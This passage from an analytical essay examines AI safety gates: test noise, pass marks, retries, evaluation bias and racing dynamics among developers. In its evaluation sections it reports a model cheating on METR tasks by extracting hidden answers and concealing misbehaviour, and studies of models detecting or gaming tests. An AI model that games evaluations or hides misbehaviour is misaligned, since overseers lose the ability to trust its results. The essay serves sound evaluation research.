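The advice changes if the noise is log-convex, as in the Pareto distribution, where the lowest result is the most common and much higher ones occur occasionally. The pass mark should then be the lowest result a player can get with the equilibrium effort, and everyone who reaches it should share the prize equally. Players make that effort because slightly less would bring a real risk of failing, so they all pass. With two players and the simplest Pareto noise, the gain from more effort is 0.50 under this scheme and 0.33 when the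 winner takes everything.

A safety test might have noise of this second kind if attackers usually find all of a model's weaknesses but occasionally miss most of them. A low pass mark with a reward for everyone who passes would then motivate developers best. Evaluators rarely know enough about how the errors are distributed to choose between the two designs.

Two differences limit how far these results apply to a safety gate. In the paper, the same result decides who passes and who wins, whereas an AI developer passes a gate by being safe and wins the race by being fast or capable. A regulator also cares more about keeping unsafe models out than about total effort, which is the organiser's goal. With symmetric log-concave noise, each player fails the organiser's best pass mark half the time, and a developer that had spent a year on a model would press hard for a waiver.

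One of the paper's findings does support simple gates. Drugov and colleagues prove that, for these two families of noise, paying players according to their exact scores motivates them no better than the best combination of a mark and ranked prizes. This holds for any payment rule that treats identical players alike, never pays less for a better result and keeps to the same budget.

### When nobody knows the standard in advance

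Developers face a similar problem when the test is accurate but they do not know how strict the evaluator will be. Calfee and Craswell study this problem for courts in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), using the same model as in their *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In the model, a company chooses how much risk to impose on others and pays for the damage only if a court finds the risk too high.

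Uncertainty has two opposing effects on how careful the company is. The company may escape blame, which makes it less careful. But extra care reduces its chance of being blamed, which can make it more careful than it should be.

Suppose the socially best level of risk is 5 points, each point causes expected damage of 1, and the court's standard varies around the best level with a standard deviation of 2. At the best level, one more point of risk earns the company 1. The company pays for the added damage only half the time, so it expects to keep 0.5. But the extra point also raises its chance of being held liable by about 20 percentage points, and being held liable costs 5, for an expected loss of 1.0. The company therefore takes less risk than is socially best.

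If the best level of risk is only 1 point, the gain is still 0.5, but the expected loss falls to 0.2, so the company takes too much risk. The court's errors are unbiased in both cases. Calfee and Craswell conclude that companies are most likely to be too careless when the right level of care brings the risk almost to zero. Most people would want the risk from an engineered pathogen to be that low.

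The effect of uncertainty depends heavily on the penalty for a slight violation. If the company pays only for the damage beyond what the standard allows, that penalty is close to zero, and uncertainty always makes the company too careless. Companies that dislike risk are more careful than these calculations suggest.

A safety gate most resembles another case in the paper, a fixed fine, because a developer that fails loses the value of the release however much harm the model would have done. Under a fixed fine, the incentive is the fine multiplied by the density of the uncertainty, as at a noisy gate. A court could in principle set the fine so that this incentive matches the harm. At a gate, customers and rivals determine the value of the release, so the incentive would match the harm only by coincidence.

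*Probabilistic Compliance*, a later article on legal uncertainty, examines how likely a company's position is to comply with the law rather than what level of deterrence is best. In its framework, lower uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions. The two results are compatible, because a company can move closer to what the law requires and still end up further from what would be best for society.

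### Retries and repeated gates

An unsafe model with a 10 per cent chance of passing a test has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.9⁵). If models must instead pass three independent tests, each with a 10 per cent false-pass rate, only 0.1 per cent of unsafe models get through. If each test also fails 10 per cent of safe models, the three together stop 27 per cent of them.

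These figures change quickly if the errors have a common cause, such as a flaw that all the tests miss. In the table, one cause sometimes determines every result, and otherwise the errors are independent.

| How often one cause decides every result | Unsafe model passes at least one of five tries | Unsafe model passes all three gates | Safe model fails at least one of three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
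| Never | 41% | 0.1% | 27% |
| One time in ten | 38% | 1.1% | 25% |
| Half the time | 25% | 5% | 19% |
| Always | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a rare common cause of errors makes the three gates eleven times more likely to let an unsafe model through, so an evaluator who assumes the gates' errors are independent will be far too confident in a series of them. The common cause hardly changes the risk from retries, so the warning about retries remains roughly correct.

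Repeating tests also affects how much safety work a developer does. The next table uses the earlier example with a pass mark of 2, with the standard deviation set to 1. It assumes that repeated tests are free, take no time and have independent errors.

| What the developer must do | Release worth 10 | Release worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a single test | 2.8 (80%) | 0.3 (4%) |
| Pass at least one of five tests | 1.9 (95%) | 1.4 (80%) |
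| Pass three tests out of three | 3.5 (81%) | 0.0 (0%) |
| Reach the mark on average over five tests | 2.7 (94%) | 0.0 (0%) |

Free retries work like a lower pass mark. The developer with more to gain no longer needs a safety margin, so it stops below 2. The other developer, which had almost given up, now finds some safety work worthwhile. Its model improves a lot but still falls short of the pass mark, and it now reaches the public 80 per cent of the time, up from 4 per cent. Unless a rule limits retests, a regulator who counts only safety work could mistake this for progress.

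When release is worth 10, averaging the same five tests keeps almost all of the safety work and reduces false fails from 20 to 6 per cent. The developer with less to gain still does not invest, because the average of five tests is too noisy for a model near the pass mark.

### How precise current evaluations are

Current evaluations are noisy enough for these effects to matter. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an assessment of an Anthropic model. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours, and the model completed all of it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

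If a gate stopped any model that completed the attack at least 3 times in 10 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would still pass 38 per cent of the time. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the confidence interval for the success rate would narrow to 21 to 40 per cent. Ten times as many attempts make the interval only about a third as wide, and the extra attempts are expensive when each one can use 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

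A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference of at least three successes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. Small differences between rivals are even weaker evidence of a difference in capability. Axios, in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), reported 2 successes in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI's later post gives 3.

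Whether imprecision helps or hurts the developer depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the pass mark allows a success rate of up to 50 per cent, and a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. If the evaluator must show that the rate is above 50 per cent, the model passes. If the developer must show that it is below 50 per cent, the model fails, because the confidence interval extends to 65 per cent. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the model would pass under either rule. The first rule gives developers no reason to pay for precise tests, and a developer with a dangerous model would do best with as few attempts as possible. The second rule makes precision valuable to any developer that believes its model is safe.

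*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends something close to the second rule for studies of whether a model helps people cause harm. It argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so researchers should plan studies with at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. A non-significant difference should count as evidence of safety only if an equivalence test shows that any effect lies within limits set beforehand.

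Some disagreements are about how to score a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that the model completes 50% of the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
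|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A gate that stopped models above 50 hours would pass this model under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, but stop it under the other two methods. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The suite also has few tasks long enough to measure such a model. The Decoder counts only five tasks out of 228 that take 16 hours or more.

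### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Tests are least informative about rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evaluators should change their beliefs when a test produces no harmful answers. One of the paper's main examples uses 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

The same arithmetic shows how much this kind of gate rewards safety work. Suppose a model passes only if it gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, and the developer can halve its rate of harmful answers.

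| Rate of harmful answers | Chance of passing | Chance after halving the rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 77% | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.3 |

If a model gives a dangerous answer 1 time in 100,000, the developer would invest almost nothing in halving that rate, because the model passes anyway. Yet this rare danger matters most if the answer could help someone make a biological weapon. At 1 in 100, halving the rate gains the developer little because the model will probably still fail. The incentive for safety work is strongest between these two rates, as the formula for a noisy gate predicts.

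At a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on a safety benchmark is about 14 times more likely from the safer of the two models, so it is good evidence. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Adding more prompts is an inefficient way to reduce test errors. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. An evaluator learns as much from one failed attack of this kind as from about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. An evaluator learns nothing from an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, however high its success rate. Evaluators therefore need to know how an attack's success rate differs between safe and unsafe models, which developers omit when they report only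 how often attacks succeed.

### Bias, which averaging does not remove

Averaging cancels out random errors but not bias, which is an error in the same direction every time. For instance, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates their time horizons, and this limit understates what they can do. It does little harm to an estimate of the trend, because it makes results comparable over time. But the same limit would let models that should fail through a gate with a fixed pass mark for dangerous capabilities.

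If the test overstates safety by an amount b, the incentive at the gate becomes V × f(m − s − b). The developer gains the same from raising b as from raising s, so it will spend its money on whichever is cheaper to raise.

If a test overstates safety, an evaluator who reduces its noise before finding the bias can make releases less safe. Suppose the test in the earlier example, with a pass mark of 2 and release worth 10, overstates safety by 1. With a standard deviation of 1, the developer chooses a safety level of 2.1, down from 2.8 without the bias. If the evaluator now averages 100 tests, the developer needs a smaller margin against bad luck and cuts safety to 1.3. Without the bias, the developer would choose 2.2 after the same averaging, which is still above the mark.

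One likely source of bias is that models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best.

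This measures what models can do when researchers ask them. It does not show how often they consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer. Li and colleagues also describe biases in both directions. A model may behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it concludes that a simulation has no real consequences. In a capabilities test, it may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

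*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. Its experiments traced signals of awareness inside the models and showed that researchers could manipulate them. Comparing a model's behaviour when these signals are strengthened and weakened could eventually help evaluators estimate how much awareness biases test results.

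*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The paper also discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to act covertly against their instructions. The training reduced the covert behaviour that researchers observed, but it also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. A developer that paid for this training could not tell from the test results alone how much safer its models had become.

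A model's recognition that it is being tested can also be a shared cause of errors within a single test. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one way of behaving once it detects a test, thousands of its answers may provide little more information than that single choice.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of the test environment, cheated, and tried to conceal misbehaviour. Seeing this behaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR could become more concerned if future models show much less of it, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which conventional pre-release tests do not provide.

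## How news of a rival's progress changes safety work

If a gate result becomes public, rivals learn who is ahead. They know from a pass on the safeguards test that a release is near. A failed test for dangerous capabilities can worry them just as much, because it shows the other developer has a model capable enough to be dangerous.

A developer that learns it is behind may put in less effort, which is called the discouragement effect. It may also take more risk to stay in the race, as the follower does in *Hail Mary Pass*.

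### Gambling before giving up

Suppose staying in the race costs a developer 1 and winning is worth 10. The developer can follow a careful plan or a reckless one. Both are equally fast on average, but luck adds normally distributed noise to the final gap between the developer and its rival, with a standard deviation of 0.5 steps under the careful plan and 2 steps under the reckless one.

| Steps behind | Chance of winning, careful plan | Chance of winning, reckless plan | Best choice |
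|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Either plan |
| 1 | 2% | 31% | Reckless plan |
| 2 | Almost 0% | 16% | Reckless plan |
| 3 | Almost 0% | 7% | Drop out |

A developer that is one or two steps behind chooses the reckless plan, because only that plan wins often enough to justify staying in the race. At three steps behind, even the reckless plan does not justify staying. A leader does better with the careful plan. When it is one step ahead, it wins 98 per cent of the time with the careful plan and 69 per cent with the reckless one.

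A safety gate changes this if being reckless means skipping safety work. If a careful model passes the gate 80 per cent of the time and a reckless one 20 per cent, a developer one step behind now wins only 6 per cent of the time by being reckless. It drops out rather than taking that risk, which leaves one fewer competitor in the race.

### Racing or pacing

In this example, the leader's only response to the follower is to stay careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms can react. Each sees how far the other has got and chooses its own speed at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow with the distance above it. Unlike a gate, the threshold does not stop a firm from moving past it.

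The paper compares racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which two firms at the threshold advance exactly as fast as it moves. Under pacing, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader waits if doing so is in the leader's own interest. The follower can go at full speed without adding risk because only the most capable technology is dangerous.

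An example with invented rates shows when racing and pacing are each an equilibrium. Suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 15 per cent. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 5 per cent a year. If both develop only as fast as safety advances, which is half of full speed, each firm's profit grows by 2.5 per cent. For simplicity, the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold.

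The firms give up 2.5 points of growth by pacing together, and they avoid the risk. If the risk is below 2.5 per cent a year, they do better by racing. An agreement to pace would not last in that case, because either firm can get at least the racing payoff by going at full speed, whatever its rival does.

If a firm has a small lead over a rival that will race no matter what, slowing to the threshold speed means giving up 10 points of growth (half of 20) and avoiding the risk only until the rival overtakes it. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10 per cent a year. When the risk is between 2.5 and 10 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

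In general, with g for the speed of safety as a share of full speed, α for the growth a firm gets from its own progress and β for what it loses to its rival's, the two boundaries are:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

| Speed of safety progress | Only racing if the yearly risk is below | Only pacing if the yearly risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of full speed | 3.75% | 15% |
| 50% of full speed | 2.5% | 10% |
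| 80% of full speed | 1% | 4% |

A higher risk favours pacing. Faster safety progress does too, because the firms give up less growth by pacing. Stronger rivalry makes pacing possible at lower risks, because firms that mostly take profit from each other gain little by racing together. It does not make racing easier to escape. According to the formulas, if each firm's progress took 19 per cent from the other instead of 15, the lower boundary would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent and the upper one would stay at 10.

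When risk grows with distance from the threshold, the model uses the constant risk that would make racing equally attractive. A firm's patience then also matters, because a patient firm gives more weight to the high risks late in a race. If the risk starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost at full speed, because racing firms then stay close to the threshold and face little danger.

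Where both equilibria exist, a leader's decision to slow down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a firm at the threshold has a small lead and earns 0.345 per unit of its current profit if it races at once. If it slows down, it earns 0.340 if the follower keeps racing after drawing level, and 0.370 if the follower joins it in pacing. The 0.370 is a new calculation from the same figures. The leader therefore has to believe that the follower will slow down once they are level, so knowing the follower's current position is not enough.

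Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If safety is far behind, waiting for it to catch up means giving up too much growth and facing danger for too long, so the leader keeps racing. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before capability is far ahead of safety.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also analyses firms that see a rival's model only when it goes into use, after a fixed delay. Each firm keeps to the pace of safety as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival doing the same, and races otherwise. A firm that cheats can therefore race for the whole delay before its rival reacts, and it keeps the lead it gains.

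The longest delay that allows pacing depends heavily on the risk. With the same invented rates, safety at half speed and a discount rate of 8 per cent, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 3 months at a yearly risk of 2.6 per cent, 14 months at 3 per cent and 6 years at 5 per cent. Pacing is possible whatever the delay if the risk is 10 per cent or more. Below the lower boundary, it is impossible however short the delay. If growth, risk and discounting were all five times as fast, as they might be in AI, each limit would be a fifth as long, so 14 months would become about 3. Racing is also an equilibrium at every level of delay.

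The paper argues for embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR who follow a developer's research from inside the company, because their reports on models before release shorten the time in which a firm can cheat without being noticed. Publishing the result of a gate would do the same if the gate came before internal use, but the result of a gate just before general release would reveal little that the release itself did not.

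I think the theoretical model understates the problem of hidden progress, because in it an AI system brings neither profit nor danger until it is released. A real developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its research, which would make a hidden lead more valuable. An unreleased system can also cause harm, and rivals who could not see it would not know the risk had risen.

### When stopping is final

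In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning from what it has built. Development itself creates a risk of disaster that lasts until both firms have stopped. In the model too, nothing prevents a firm from continuing if it wants to.

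If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where a firm would stop even if its rival made no further progress. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. The race also goes at least as far as a firm without competition would. In one of the paper's examples, in which the firms share profits according to their relative progress, a firm alone would stop after about 1.9 units of progress, and two rivals stop by about 3.5. The risk of disaster per unit of time is nearly twice as high at 3.5 as at 1.9.

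When news that a firm has stopped reaches its rival late, the firm that stops first is at a disadvantage. Its technology stands still while its rival keeps gaining on it, and the danger continues. Each firm would therefore rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both can race until disaster strikes, even though both would prefer to stop together. If the delay is short enough and payoffs meet a further condition, the race ends in every equilibrium. The firms still go past the point where they would have stopped with immediate news, by an amount comparable to the average delay.

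Fudenberg and Koh then make each firm unsure whether its rival is a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate levels of trust, faster news does not always help. A firm that stops first loses less, because its rival reacts sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, which tempts each to let the other go first. As news speeds up, the equilibrium in which both stop at once can therefore disappear, then return once news is fast enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can resume development at any time, which is closer to the situation of a developer that pauses after failing a gate. The version in which stopping is irreversible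 fits a company that disbands its teams or gives up its chips.

### How people respond to a rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests how people play the race in which two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Like the other experiments here, it does not test pacing. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. After every round, both players saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

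Neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions held up. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their taste for risk in a separate task did not predict their choices. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the share was 64 per cent. (One figure caption reverses this difference, but the paper's summary table and regressions both show more Unsafe choices at the low risk.) *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that an evolutionary model of the same game predicts 99 per cent Unsafe at the low risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the high one. People responded far less to the size of the risk than this version of the model predicts.

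Players seemed to respond more to each other. Among those who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a model of the preregistered kind, which allows some pairs to be generally riskier than others, the ratio falls to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from differences between pairs.

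The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

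The rules also give a follower a reason to choose Unsafe besides fear of losing. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer the setback, so a player who is certain to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe and earns more in every round (2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one). A real developer that is losing the race can still cause a disaster, and a gate could stop its model.

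### Effort when quitting is possible

Unlike in that experiment, the follower in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) could save money by dropping out. In the laboratory, 94 people competed in 470 two-player races. In each round, both players chose no, low or high effort (0, 1 or 2), and high effort cost four times as much as low effort. The first to collect 16 points of knowledge won the prize. If both players invested in a round, each gained an extra point from the other's work.

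In theory, a follower two or more points behind quits immediately, and the leader continues at low effort. Tied players both choose high effort. When the gap is one point, players choose partly at random. The table compares the theory's predictions for ties and for gaps of two or more points with the average effort across all gaps.

| Position at the start of a round | Theory | Long races | Short races |
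|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Leaders invested more than followers, as the discouragement effect predicts. But followers kept investing even though, in theory, most of them should have stopped, and even though players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. The differences between positions mostly grew in the second half of the sessions, so some players may have learned when to give up. However, Kassab and Xie cite an earlier experiment by Zizzo in which leaders invested no more than followers.

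Shared knowledge gave followers a reason to stay in the race. Players invested more after a round in which both had gained the extra point, but both gained it only if both had just invested, so part of the effect may be habit. A safety evaluation result that included details of which safeguards had worked could similarly help a follower.

Each experiment tests a different part of the theory that followers gamble before they drop out. The Safe-or-Unsafe race, which has no option to quit, gives weak support for the claim that players take more risk when behind. In the patent race, which offers no risky shortcut, people quit less readily than predicted. An experiment would have to offer both choices to find how far behind a gambler gives up. None of the players faced a gate. All of them could see their rival's position, so the results do not show what happens when it is hidden.

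### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* compared 340 human records of play in the Safe-or-Unsafe race with 60 records from each of seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, through 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but its rival's last choice was one of the weakest predictors of what it did next, whereas for people it was the best predictor.

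The researchers also ran races with three to five players and gave some models a personality in the prompt. The table shows how often two of these models chose Unsafe.

| Position | GPT-5-nano, no personality | GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking personality | GPT-5.4-nano, no personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lead or tied for it | 20% | 63% | 84% |
| In the middle | 30% | 54% | 85% |
| Last | 33% | 50% | 86% |

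GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind if it had no assigned personality, but more when it was ahead if it had a risk-seeking one. The second pattern could arise even if leading didn't make the model take more risks, because Unsafe choices move a player forward and so put risk-takers in the lead. The same problem affects the human data. An experiment could avoid it by assigning positions at random, as Kassab and Xie partly did by giving one player a head start.

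The wording of the prompt mattered much more than position in the race. Among models tested with six personalities, switching from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models kept track of the race. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. These results are therefore poor evidence about how companies would behave.

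### Whether to publish gate results

The argument for publishing gate results is that rivals can sustain pacing more easily when they can see each other's progress. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, disaster can be more likely when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know nothing. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states cut back on safety when they learn that the race is close.

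The models differ mainly in whether developers can respond to what their rivals do next. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once. A team that learns a rival's capability can judge how much safety it can maintain without falling behind, but no rival can punish it for choosing too little. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms keep watching each other, and a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same, so news of a rival's progress deters cheating.

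This deterrent works only if both firms care about their future competition, as they do when they sell competing products year after year and expect to continue. It would fail in a race to a single decisive system, because the winner would have no reason to fear what its rivals did afterwards. The risk must also be high enough for pacing to serve the firms better than racing, and the firms must believe it is. If they think the danger is small, published results only show them how close the race is.

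The effect of the news also depends on how much it reveals. A detailed capability score shows rivals how large the gap is, and knowing this leads a close follower to gamble. To sustain an agreed pace, two firms that start level each need to know only whether the other has kept to it. An embedded evaluator could confirm this without publishing the score. If one firm is ahead, the evaluator would also have to announce when the other had caught up, so that the leader knew when to stop waiting.

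Whether developers should publish their waivers is harder to judge. If they react as the players in the Safe-or-Unsafe race seemed to, news that one developer has skipped a gate will make others more likely to skip theirs. Expecting this reaction may deter a developer from granting itself a waiver. Once it has granted one, however, publishing it would make other developers more likely to skip gates, while keeping it secret would only give the developer more time to build its lead.

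## Gates at frontier AI developers and how they have held

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each run their own safety gates. They choose the tests, set the pass marks and decide whether a model that fails may go ahead anyway, and they also bear any losses from delay.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI takes a model through research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research it trains and tests the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment employees use the model for practical work, and during external deployment people outside the company get access. Under OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model needs a safety review to advance to each stage. The reviewers look for different things as the model advances. Early in training OpenAI does not yet trust the model's behaviour and relies mainly on containment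 and monitoring. Later, when the model can reach more systems, its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) counts for more.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases what the company must do at each stage on what the model can do. It tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage). A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat.

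| Finding | During development and internal use | Before release outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| High in biology and chemistry | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse |
| High in cybersecurity | Security controls, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against misuse |
| High in AI self-improvement | Security controls | No specific safeguard listed |
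| Critical in any of the three | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls of a Critical standard | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

Within a stage, OpenAI runs some tests in parallel. Every covered model gets automated tests for all the tracked capabilities, and slower "deep dives" by outside experts or laboratories follow only where OpenAI wants more evidence. The safeguards review formally comes after the capability finding, but OpenAI starts building safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

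OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the group finds the safeguards too weak, it can recommend stronger ones, more tests or a narrower deployment, and it is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Failing this gate therefore normally leads to such measures, and only a Critical finding calls for a halt. OpenAI keeps a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which partly overlaps with the first.

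### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, assigns it a safety level, and promises not to release it until the protections for that level are in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, rebuilt the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It also weakened the promise to stop, as the clauses about rivals show.

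By the end of November 2026, Anthropic was holding models back at all three points. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the company had postponed training its next model, limited the internal use of another while testing continued, and delayed the general release of some advanced models that did not yet meet its standards. Anthropic decides for itself when each hold ends.

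Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before externally releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels". The September 2025 revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### The developer as its own gatekeeper

An invented example shows why a developer may waive a failure that the public would want it to repair. Suppose the repair takes six weeks and each week of delay costs the developer 2, for a total of 12. Releasing the model without the repair would cause expected harm of 30, and a quarter of that, 7.5, would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer therefore saves 4.5 by skipping the repair, even though the repair would prevent harm of 30 at a cost of 12.

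The developer would keep to its gate if the repair took less than 3.75 weeks, or if the developer bore more than 40 per cent of the harm. A close rival makes a waiver more tempting, as in the two-gate example. A recent scandal makes it less tempting, because customers, courts and politicians would blame the company more for the next one.

A strict gate can also help a developer hire scarce researchers and put pressure on its rivals to copy it, if Dario Amodei's account of hiring at Anthropic is right. Amodei writes in an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted at length in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Thezvi suspects that some candidates cite whatever practice will get them the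 job, and he thinks Anthropic's standards are too low to be worth racing towards.

A company can also change a gate to avoid the embarrassment of openly waiving it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, after its evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. By then the policy included general capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The main page listing the policy's versions did not flag the dropped promise, though a marked-up document linked from it discussed the change.

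This was a milder lapse than releasing a model that had failed. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the protections for the danger that evaluators had found, and said it had ruled out the need for fourth-level ones. But the company gave up a commitment to prepare the next gate before it had a model waiting to pass it. A developer that sets a pass mark after seeing its model's results has an obvious incentive to set it where the model passes.

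### Clauses about rivals

The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the same conditions.

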